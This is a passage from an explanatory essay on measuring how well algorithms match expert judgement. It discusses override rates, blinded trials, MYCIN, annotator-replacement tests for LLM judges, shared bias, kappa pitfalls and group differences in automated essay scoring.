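Administrators can make the same mistake without running a study if they conclude that a program is right 97% of the time because trained staff override only 3% of its recommendations. Staff may accept a recommendation because they are busy, because an override requires a written explanation, or because they expect a manager to question the override. A low override rate can therefore mean that the program is excellent or that staff have stopped checking its recommendations.

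Officials using the UK government's Consult tool, for example, left its themes unchanged for 73% of replies on disability benefits. That figure is a fair guide to how much correction a similar exercise would need, but it doesn't show how often the officials would have chosen the same themes without seeing the tool's answers first.

Override rates are more informative when an office reports them separately for each kind of recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) does this for radiologists who used an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists diagnosed a clot 84.1% of the time when the AI reported one, and agreed 97.2% of the time when it reported none. High agreement on the negatives is partly expected, because these radiologists diagnosed a clot in only about 12% of scans on average. If the AI had chosen its negatives at random, they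 would still have agreed with about 88% of them. Neither agreement rate shows who was right in the disagreements, or what the radiologists would have decided without the tool.

Review times can sometimes show that an expert did not check the algorithm's answer. If a file takes ten minutes to read and a caseworker accepts a recommendation every five seconds, the caseworker cannot be relying on the file. A long review time is weaker evidence that a check did happen, since someone can spend ten minutes looking for reasons to accept the recommendation.

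Successful appeals provide a judgement from outside the office, but only about the people who appeal. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 claimants appeal and 40 of them win. The office can't treat the 80% success rate as the program's error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It also can't assume that it was right about the 950 people who didn't appeal. Even if the tribunal never makes a mistake, the number of wrongful refusals could be anything from 40 to 990.

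### When acceptance is informed

An office may have good reason to show its staff the algorithm's output, because doing so could improve decisions. The output may reveal something the staff overlooked, and they may catch some of the algorithm's errors. A study can test whether this happens by recording each expert's decision before and after the expert sees the output, then checking both decisions against the truth.

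*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) measured how seeing an AI's findings changed clinicians' assessments of diseases of the larynx, or voice box. Clinicians made 800 assessments unaided and then reviewed each one with a card showing the AI's findings. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. They corrected 99 wrong assessments and made 43 correct ones wrong, so about 70% of the changes that affected correctness were improvements. The share of precancerous or malignant lesions they detected rose from 53.9% to 75.0%, with little change in false alarms.

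These clinicians may even have accepted too little of the AI's advice. The AI alone was right for 71.4% of the patients in the study, well above the clinicians' accuracy after they had seen its findings. An evaluator who worried only about automation bias would miss the opposite error, where experts reject good advice.

The reasons people give for changing their minds also suggest that they sometimes check the algorithm's answer and sometimes defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed a category, their reasons were split fairly evenly among three groups: the AI output showed something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, or the cause was something else or unclear. When only their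 confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. These explanations are imperfect evidence, since people don't always know why they changed their minds.

Sánchez suggests that acceptance is more likely to be informed when the output is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a spot that the software has marked, and in randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy, AI support of this kind improved detection. Checking a written diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This explanation is plausible, but Sánchez presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

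### Decide first, see the output afterwards

The laryngeal study could separate agreement from acceptance because the clinicians answered once before seeing the card and again afterwards. The first answers show how far they independently agree with the AI, and the second show what they do with its advice. An office could do the same with a random sample of claims, hiding the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a decision. This takes extra time, and caseworkers who know that help is coming may put less effort into the first decision.

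Some researchers leave a gap between the two readings, so that readers are less likely to remember the case or defend their earlier answer. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six cardiologists looked for heart-muscle disease in 403 electrocardiograms. A month later, with no feedback on their first answers, they read the same recordings in a new random order with the AI's output. But the unaided reading always came first, so practice could account for part of any improvement. Having half the readers start with the AI would deal with that, as long as the gap was long enough for them to forget its answers.

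### AI ECHO INSIGHT

Another approach is to hide who or what produced the draft. AI ECHO INSIGHT, a randomised trial at the American health care organisation Kaiser Permanente, did this with echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting*, the plan was to divide 1,200 patients' past scans among three groups. An AI system wrote the preliminary report in one group, a sonographer (a specialist in taking such scans) in another, and a cardiologist in the third. A different cardiologist then finalised each report without knowing its source.

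The blinded cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones, according to Buzby's (2026) report on the November 2026 presentation of the results, *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*. They made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human drafts, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*. This met the trial's criterion for the AI to count as no worse. Since the cardiologists didn't know which drafts came from a machine, neither trust in AI nor suspicion of it can explain the similar rates.

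The rates still measure acceptance. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), defines the "accuracy rate" as the share of scans for which the final report does not differ significantly from the draft. In an interview quoted by O'Sullivan, Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved, told the website Medical News Today that the trial had no independent measure of diagnostic accuracy, because the reviewers had already seen the interpretation they were judging.

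Blinding makes a draft's influence on the experts similar for AI and human drafts but does not remove it, and this influence can hide a real difference. Suppose that cardiologists working from scratch would disagree with 60% of AI drafts and 50% of human drafts. If they accept the draft anyway in half of those cases, they will change 30% of AI drafts and 25% of human drafts. The gap shrinks from ten points to five, which makes it easier for the AI to pass a test of whether it is no worse than humans.

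The overall rate also combined different results. Tadwalkar pointed out that the AI did about as well as sonographers but worse than cardiologists. It was better at assessing the heart's pumping function than at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, where an underestimate could delay valve replacement. A change to any one of 15 measurements counted as substantial, so a small correction to a leaking valve's grade weighed as much as a missed case of severe stenosis.

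The trial made two comparisons that depend less on the draft. The first was with the reports that cardiologists had originally written for the same scans, and reports finalised from AI drafts agreed more closely with these. The second, included in the registered plan, was with a consensus of the finalised reports. The original reports are the more useful reference because the cardiologists who wrote them had not seen the trial's drafts, though Tadwalkar noted that these reports may also be wrong.

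### Planting known errors

An office without enough staff for double readings can test its reviewers as Dratsch and colleagues did, by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong. If caseworkers correct 15 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 30%. Suppose they also override 3% of the program's ordinary recommendations, and all of those overrides are justified. If they catch real errors at the same 30% rate, the program is wrong about 0.03 / 0.30 = 10% of the time, and the caseworkers miss errors in about 7% of its recommendations.

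The estimate depends on the quality of the planted cases. If the planted errors are too obvious, the office will underestimate how many real errors caseworkers miss. If there are too many, caseworkers will come to distrust the program more than they normally do. The office also needs to know the right answers to the planted cases from evidence that the program did not influence. If a caseworker accepts a planted error, the office must remove it before it affects a claimant.

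## Is it enough to agree with experts as often as they agree with each other?

Suppose the benefits office has its caseworkers decide 1,000 claims without seeing the program's answers. The program agrees with a typical caseworker on 75% of the claims, and two caseworkers typically agree with each other on 75% as well. Many evaluators would pass the program, since it seems interchangeable with a caseworker, and requiring 90% agreement would hold it to a standard that no caseworker meets.

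There are good reasons to judge an algorithm against how often experts agree with each other. Experts' decisions contain noise, and no algorithm can predict one person's slips, so perfect agreement is impossible. The baseline also comes from the same cases as the algorithm's score, so it reflects how hard the task is, unlike a fixed scale that labels kappas "moderate" or "substantial". The Incubator for AI relied on this comparison when it concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

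The last step of the argument, from agreeing as often as an expert to being as good as one, is weak. Two decision-makers can agree equally often with a group of experts and still differ greatly in accuracy, depending on which cases they and the experts agree on.

### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University faced this problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the MYCIN team's review of its own tests, describes two early studies of 15 cases each, in which specialists approved about 75% of the program's advice. The team was disappointed because it wanted 90% before anyone used MYCIN on patients. But nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored, and some reviewers, who knew they were judging a computer, seemed stricter than they would have been with a colleague.

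*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a third study that dealt with both problems. The researchers took ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records and collected ten prescriptions for each. One was MYCIN's and one was the treatment the patient had received. The others came from five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

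| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 42.5% | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, so MYCIN's 65% looked much better than its earlier 75% had. The team decided that its 90% target had probably been unrealistic. The comparison with faculty is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed in a way specialists found acceptable, although it led the highest-rated faculty member by just two ratings out of 80.

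The last column is based on more than opinion, because the hospital eventually identified the organism in each case. MYCIN did well on this measure too, but the humans rank differently in the two columns. The faculty member the evaluators rated lowest never missed a treatable infection, while the one they rated highest missed one. Coverage is also an incomplete standard, because a doctor can avoid misses by prescribing several broad antibiotics at once, as the county hospital's physicians tended to do.

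A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* shows that agreeing with experts as often as they agreed with each other was a low standard. Two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. Since they accepted 53.5% of prescriptions overall, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.18. Some of these cases probably had more than one defensible treatment.

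The analysis also scored each evaluator's own choices by how often the other evaluators approved of them. The evaluators averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than any of the ten prescribers. MYCIN therefore beat the baseline set by Stanford faculty but fell short of the one set by the national specialists.

The team acknowledged that it counted MYCIN's answer as correct when the experts had chosen the same treatment, even if that treatment later proved mistaken. Its reasons were that an infection may come from a rare organism nobody could have expected, and that patients sometimes die after the best available treatment. Judging a decision by the evidence available at the time is fair to the decider, but agreement with experts does not separate unavoidable mistakes from those that a better reading of the same evidence would have prevented.

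### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who use language models to label data have since turned the human baseline into a formal test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace the human annotators who label the items.

1. At least three annotators and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
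2. The evaluator leaves out one annotator. For each item, the evaluator counts how many of the remaining annotators the model matches, and how many the left-out annotator matches.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The evaluator subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more than the model. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the reduced share.
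5. The evaluator repeats this for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests, so that on average no more than 5% of the model's wins are flukes.
6. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of annotators it beats, is at least 0.5.

Suppose three caseworkers and a program each decide 100 claims. The program is closer than the first caseworker to the other two on 16 claims, the caseworker is closer on 22, and they tie on 62. Counting ties for both, the program scores 78% and the caseworker 84%. The allowance for experts lowers the score the program has to beat by 20 points, to 64%, and 78% is significantly higher than that. The program passes if it does equally well against one of the other two caseworkers.

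With the allowance for crowd workers, the program would have to beat 74%, and 78% would not be significantly higher. A program can therefore pass even if it matches the group somewhat less well than each expert does, and the allowance is largest where the people are most expensive. That may be a sensible way to spend a research budget, but passing does not show that the program is as good as an expert.

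Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed when given a suitable prompt. The exception was a task in which experts compared two conversations with chatbots.

They also prove that when annotators choose among categories, the judge with the best possible score is one that always gives the annotators' majority vote. This judge never loses to the left-out annotator. If the annotator voted with the majority, both gave the same answer and tie. If the annotator voted for something else, the judge wins because the majority answer has more support among the remaining annotators.

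The theorem follows from what the test measures. Calderon and colleagues assume that nobody has the true labels and use the annotators' collective answers in their place. A model would match fewer annotators each time it corrected a mistake made by the majority.

### AltRA-Test

In many data sets each person labels only a few items, so there is no fixed annotator to leave out. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) compares panels instead. The AltRA-Test draws a random sample of items, takes three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels on every item with the model's label and recalculates alpha. The test repeats this many times, and the model passes if the mixed panel's agreement is within a set margin of the human panel's in at least 95% of repetitions.

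The margin is a tenth of the humans' disagreement. If the human panel's alpha is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.67 and still pass. If the human alpha is 0.20, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.12. The test is more lenient when people agree less. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

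They tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every kind of data. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and data set (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed the test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed the test on a data set concerning loneliness, where the human panel's alpha was 0.90. In 49 of the 71 passes, swapping in the model raised the panel's agreement.

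The best evidence in favour of the human baseline comes from CIFAR-10H, one of the 20 sets, where agreement was an excellent guide to accuracy. It contains small pictures of animals and vehicles for which researchers already had the correct labels, and people label them with an average accuracy of 94%. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Of the nine that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

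People who mislabel such pictures probably make mostly scattered mistakes, so one would expect the test to work on these pictures. It also worked well in simulations where annotators erred independently. With 200 items, it passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. When Omar and colleagues gave the humans and the model a common bias, the test still passed fewer than 5% of worse models. But they defined a worse model as one with more noise than the humans, so a model with the same bias and less noise would not count as worse. They state that the test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

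### What shared bias does to the baseline

A simple model shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose experts score cases on a scale, such as severity of illness, and each score is the sum of three unrelated parts. The first is the true value for the case. The second is a bias that all the experts share, which raises their scores for some cases and lowers them for others. The third is noise that differs from expert to expert. Let these parts make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance in each expert's scores.

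The correlation between two sets of scores is the variance they have in common, divided by the product of their standard deviations. If we set an expert's total variance to 1, this gives:

- two experts: (0.40 + 0.30) / (1 × 1) = 0.70
- a perfect measure of the truth and an expert: 0.40 / (√0.40 × 1) = 0.63
- a measure of the truth plus the shared bias and an expert: 0.70 / (√0.70 × 1) = 0.84

The human baseline is 0.70. The perfect measure fails and the biased one passes easily.

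| What the algorithm measures | Correlation with an expert | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same as another expert | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Truth alone | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Truth plus shared bias | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Shared bias plus a quarter of the truth | 0.70 | 0.27 |

The algorithm in the third row is more accurate than an individual expert because it leaves out the private noise. The algorithm in the last row is more worrying. It reproduces all of the experts' bias but gives the truth only about a quarter of the weight that they do. Its agreement with the experts matches the baseline exactly, so it looks like one more expert, but its correlation with the truth is less than half of an expert's.

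Comparing a panel of experts with one in which another measure replaces an expert does not help. The average correlation between members of a three-expert panel is 0.70. Replacing one expert with the perfect measure lowers it to 0.65, which is outside a margin of 0.03, while replacing one with the algorithm that measures truth plus bias raises it to 0.79.

Whether a perfect measure beats the baseline depends on how much bias the experts share. If they share none, it always does, because it has no noise of its own. If truth still made up 40% of the variance in this example, a perfect measure would pass as long as shared bias made up less than about 23%. But the experts' correlation of 0.70 gives only the sum of truth and bias. If all of that 0.70 were truth, a perfect measure would correlate with an expert at √0.70 = 0.84, the same as the biased algorithm in the table. An evaluator who finds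 a correlation of 0.84 could therefore be looking at a perfect measure or a biased one.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models and three human annotators grade answers to questions by comparing them with reference answers. The humans' average kappa with each other was 0.801. Han and colleagues classed 23 models as "human-like" because their agreement with the humans was close to this level, and another four as "super-consistent" because their agreement was higher. They say that the higher agreement could mean that these four models are more reliable or that they oversimplify complex judgements.

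We cannot determine which it is from agreement figures, for the reason shown in the example above. Shared bias is probably a smaller problem in this task than in most, because the graders had a correct answer in front of them. The line between the two classes is also thin, with one "super-consistent" model at a kappa of 0.804 and one "human-like" model at 0.806.

### Matching a majority vote

An algorithm can agree with a panel's majority far more often than the panel's members agree with each other. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, used a language model to grade other models' answers to clinicians' questions about health records. To check the grader, three physicians independently graded 79 of the answers. The grader matched the physicians' majority vote on 96.2% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.911, while the kappas between pairs of physicians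 ranged from 0.542 to 0.613.

A majority is easier to agree with than an individual, so the difference between those figures does not measure how far the grader beat the physicians. If each physician grades 85% of answers correctly and their errors are independent, the majority of the three is right 93.9% of the time.

| Who is grading | Agreement with one physician | Agreement with the majority of three |
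|---|---|---|
| A fourth physician, right 85% of the time | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| A grader that is always right | 85.0% | 93.9% |

If half the answers are correct, two physicians who agree 74.5% of the time have a kappa of 0.49, and the perfect grader has a kappa of 0.88 with the majority. These figures are similar to Basu's result. But the fair comparison is between the two figures in the last column, and even an ordinary physician would show some of the apparent gap.

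As with the panels of caseworkers described earlier, the vote removes individual mistakes but not shared ones. Basu's figures are equally consistent with a grader that is nearly always right and with one that applies the physicians' common habits without their individual mistakes.

Models do not always match experts this closely, though. Basu also had models label how many steps of reasoning each question required, and three physicians labelled a sample of 50 questions. The physicians' kappa with each other averaged 0.487. One model's kappa with their majority label was 0.916, and another's was 0.311.

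Whether an algorithm appears to match human agreement can depend on whether it is compared with individual raters or with their average. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with people who had rated answers in Indian languages. On whether an answer met the task's stated requirements, pairs of raters correlated at 0.474 on average. The judges correlated with individual raters at 0.418, below this human baseline, but they correlated with the average of three raters at 0.519 and so appeared to beat it. To avoid this problem, Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one rater and compare both that rater and the judges with the average of the other two. The alternative annotator test is fair in the same way, because it compares the model and the left-out annotator with the same remaining group.

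### When LLM judges agree with each other

Evaluators without human labels sometimes ask several language models to grade the same material and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. This is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because it does not even show that the models judge as people do. Mukherjee and colleagues had five model judges and three human raters grade the same 1,182 answers, and measured agreement among the models, among the humans, and between the two groups.

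| What they rated | Two judges | Two humans | A judge and a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On language and made-up content, the judges agreed with each other about as well as the humans did. But a judge and a human agreed only 58% as well as two humans did on language, and 66% as well on made-up content. The judges had a consensus of their own and were not interchangeable with the humans. On the task's requirements, which a rater can check, a judge and a human agreed 88% as well as two humans did.

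Mukherjee and colleagues expected this pattern because developers train language models on overlapping text with similar methods. The scores show that the judges share something the humans lack, but not where it came from.

Averaging more judges would cancel the noise specific to each judge and leave what they share. We can estimate the effect from the figures for language, assuming one correlation for all pairs of judges and another for all pairs of a judge and a human. The average of a very large panel of judges would correlate with one human at 0.207 / √0.356 = 0.35. This nearly equals the human baseline of 0.36, so the panel would seem almost as good as another person. But the average of an equally large panel of humans would correlate with one human at √0.357 = 0.60. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that combining judges moved the scores towards the judges' consensus rather than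 the humans'.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, report an even wider gap in a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A language model analysed the facts of 22 cases about freedom of expression. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated how thorough each step of its reasoning was compared with the court's. Alpha was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the students, yet the LLM judges' correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

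The students' figures make that conclusion less secure. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but almost all were near the top of a five-point scale, and alpha tends to be low when ratings vary so little. The average of three raters who agree this weakly is also a poor target. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, an alpha of 0.09 for single ratings implies that even a judge who knew exactly what such students would say on average could reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with these three students' average. The judges' correlation of 0.33 looks better when compared with that maximum instead of 1.

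The raters were also students supervised by an expert, so the study does not show how closely the judges would match practising human rights lawyers. The students and the judges gave the same ranking of three prompts by how thorough the resulting reasoning was.

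## What can a high average agreement hide?

Suppose the benefits office has fixed every problem described so far. Its caseworkers decide claims without seeing the program's answers, discuss the ones they disagree on, and always settle on the right decision. The program's agreement rate now equals its accuracy. But that rate is still an average over a particular set of claims, and it can hide poor performance on the claims that matter most.

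### Which cases are in the test

Suppose the caseworkers at first disagreed about 150 of 1,000 test claims, probably the harder ones. The program matches the final decision on 90 of those 150 (60%) and on 816 of the other 850 (96%), so its overall agreement rate is 90.6%. An evaluator who drops the disputed claims would report 96%. Dropping them can be reasonable, since some have no single right answer. But the program will still be used on claims like these, so the evaluator should at least report how many there were and what the program did with them.

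Even a random sample that keeps every case may contain too few of the important ones. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an automatic software grader. Of every 1,000 items it will grade, 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 contain a defect. A random sample of 100 would include about two items with defects, so missing one would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

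The alternative is to pick 40 items of each kind and then weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose the grader is right on 39 of the routine items, 30 of the borderline ones and 20 of the defects. Its weighted agreement rate is

0.95 × 39/40 + 0.03 × 30/40 + 0.02 × 20/40 = 95.9%

The grader agrees with the experts on almost 96% of items, even though it misses half of the defects it is meant to find.

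### Errors that cost different amounts

An agreement rate gives every error the same weight. If two programs each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 claims, both agree with the caseworkers 95% of the time. But the first might flag 45 valid claims and miss five invalid ones, while the second flags five valid claims and misses 45 invalid ones. If a needless investigation costs the office £100 and a missed invalid claim costs £3,000, the first program's mistakes cost £19,500 and the second's cost £135,500.

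An office might reasonably choose other weights, because an investigation can leave an honest claimant without money for weeks. It should choose the weights deliberately, because ranking programs by agreement implicitly treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

The direction of the errors also matters when an automatic judge compares AI systems. *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on computer-aided design. Each model wrote programs that draw a mechanical part, such as a pipe clamp, from adjustable measurements. The researchers then changed the measurements in 16 ways, and an automated judge checked whether the part still built correctly and kept its required features, such as evenly spaced holes. Two experts independently labelled 800 of these results without knowing the judge's verdicts, then agreed on a final label for each.

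| Model that wrote the programs | Failure rate, experts | Failure rate, judge | Share of failures the judge caught | Judge's agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.1% | 9.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 21.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.6% | 31.9% | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.6% | 38.6% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.3% | 44.6% | 92.4% | 96.3% |

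The judge's agreement with the experts averaged 98.6% across the five models, but its errors made the worst models look better than they were. For the three models that failed most often, every error was a missed failure, and the share of failures it missed rose with the failure rate. As a result, the judge found a gap of 35 points between the best and worst models, compared with the experts' 39.

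This did not change the ranking of the five models, but it could have if two bad models had had similar scores. The trend also rests on very few records. For each model, the experts checked 80 results that the judge had passed. By a rough calculation, these included about one missed failure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, three for Gemini 3.1 Pro and five for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Kappa when one answer is rare

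A high agreement rate can result from one answer being very common, so evaluators often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa helps, but it creates another problem. In the two tables below, a program and an expert agree on 90 of 100 claims. Jarmak uses the numbers in the first table.

| Invalid claims are rare | Expert: valid | Expert: invalid |
|---|---|---|
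| **Program: valid** | 85 | 5 |
| **Program: invalid** | 5 | 5 |

| Half of claims are invalid | Expert: valid | Expert: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Program: valid** | 45 | 5 |
| **Program: invalid** | 5 | 45 |

In the first table, chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second, chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.80. The lower kappa reflects a real weakness here, because the first program catches only five of the ten invalid claims, while the second catches 45 of 50.

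But kappa can also fall when the program has not got worse. For example, three offices might use a program that always catches 90% of invalid claims and clears 90% of valid ones.

| Share of claims that are invalid | Agreement rate | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 75.6% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 90% | 88.4% | 0.14 |

The third office does have reason to complain, because out of 1,000 claims the program would flag 108, and only nine of those would be invalid. But most of these flags are wrong because invalid claims are rare, and a manager who compared the three kappas would wrongly conclude that the offices had bought programs of different quality. In the extreme case, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time, and their kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

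Publishing the whole table, or at least the share of correct decisions for each answer, is safer than publishing kappa alone. Readers can calculate kappa from the table, but not the other way around.

### Automated essay scoring

Testing companies have compared essay-scoring programs with human markers for decades, so the field has unusually clear rules about how much agreement is enough. It also has unusually good evidence about the problems those rules fail to detect.

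The best-studied program is e-rater. It belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, a test of English. The program measures features of an essay, such as its rate of grammatical errors, its average word length and how rare its words are. It then adds these together, using weights that researchers chose to reproduce human markers' scores as closely as possible. ETS cites research from 2010 in which e-rater passed the human baseline discussed in the previous section, agreeing with a human marker more closely than two humans agreed with each other on one GRE task and one TOEFL task.

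Williamson, Xi and Breyer set out the usual thresholds in 2012. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report that testing programmes still commonly use them:

- The quadratic weighted kappa between program and human, or their correlation, should be at least 0.70.
- That kappa should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
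- The program's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the humans' average.

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as just as bad as one between 1 and 6. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the difference, so a one-point disagreement counts 1, a two-point disagreement counts 4 and a three-point disagreement counts 9. It then compares the result with what one would get by shuffling the program's scores at random among the essays:

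quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference after shuffling)

Suppose the program's scores and the human's scores have the same average and a standard deviation of one point each. Shuffling the scores would then give a mean squared difference of 1² + 1² = 2. If the unshuffled scores differ by one point on 40% of essays and by two points on 5%, the mean squared difference is 0.40 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.60, and the weighted kappa is 1 − 0.60 / 2 = 0.70. The program just passes, although it gives the same score as the human on only 55% of essays.

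Weighted kappa also depends on how much the test takers vary in ability. If the same disagreements occurred in a more varied group, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, shuffling the scores would give an average squared difference of 4.5. Weighted kappa would then rise to 0.87, even though the program would be no closer to the human on any essay.

A correlation of 0.70 was chosen because it means the two sets of scores share about half of their variance (0.70² = 0.49). Some of the unexplained half is human inconsistency, but Casabianca and colleagues warn that some may be irrelevant variation related to the group a test taker belongs to.

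Williamson, Xi and Breyer treat agreement as only one of five kinds of evidence in their framework. The others are whether the program suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores are consistent across tasks and test forms, and how they affect particular groups of test takers.

### Differences between groups

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) compared e-rater's scores with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The averages were almost identical for most groups. The main exception was mainland China, where e-rater's scores were much higher than the human scores. On one of the two GRE essays, the gap was 0.60 standard deviations, more than half a point on a six-point scale.

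A gap of 0.60 in one group is four times the 0.15 threshold, but an overall comparison could easily miss it. If that group makes up a tenth of test takers and nobody else has a gap, the overall gap is 0.06. The group would have to make up a quarter of all test takers for the overall gap to reach 0.15.

St George's selectors marked down some applicants, so comparing their decisions with those of the program that copied them would not have revealed the problem. With e-rater, the humans and the program scored one group differently, so an evaluator can find the problem by splitting the results by group. Working out who is right, or why they differ, is harder. Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching schools in mainland China might have taught students to memorise long passages. A human who recognised such a passage as slightly off topic would give it a low score, while e-rater would give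 it a high one for its good grammar and structure.

The critic Les Perelman of MIT offers another possible reason. Software of this kind overlooks most mistakes with articles ("a" and "the"), and in one study a classroom version of e-rater caught only about 40%. That could favour Mandarin speakers, who often find English articles difficult. But Bridgeman and colleagues found no such gap for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin, which supports the coaching explanation. On the TOEFL, however, a 2012 study found that e-rater tended to inflate essay scores for students from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea as well as China, according to The Hechinger Report, and coaching in mainland China alone cannot explain that.

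Perelman also reports that e-rater scored African American test takers' GRE essays lower than humans did. He thinks this is because e-rater is good at detecting non-standard verb forms, which some African American varieties of English use.

In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, ETS researchers Ramineni and Williamson (2018) also looked for the causes, considering whether e-rater, the human markers or both were at fault. The humans seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up all of its features with fixed weights. For example, a human might decide that an essay with no real argument can't score above 3, however well written it is. A weighted sum has no such ceiling, so good enough grammar can make up for a missing argument.

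According to Ramineni and Williamson, the differences did not harm test takers because the GRE used e-rater only to check the human score. If the two scores differed by more than a set amount, the e-rater score did not replace human judgement. Averaging the two scores would have passed half of any group difference on to the test taker. Bridgeman and colleagues took their results as further support for checking instead of averaging.

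Results still need to be checked by group when the scoring method changes. ETS researchers had GPT-4o, a now outdated language model, score more than 13,000 student essays. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) gives the averages.

| Essays | Human average | GPT-4o average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

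Adding 0.9 points to every score would make the overall averages match exactly, but Asian American students would still get 0.2 points less than the humans gave them. E-rater made the opposite error for several Asian countries, giving higher scores than humans did. The Hechinger Report notes that sample essays or small changes to the instructions might reduce the error for Asian American students.

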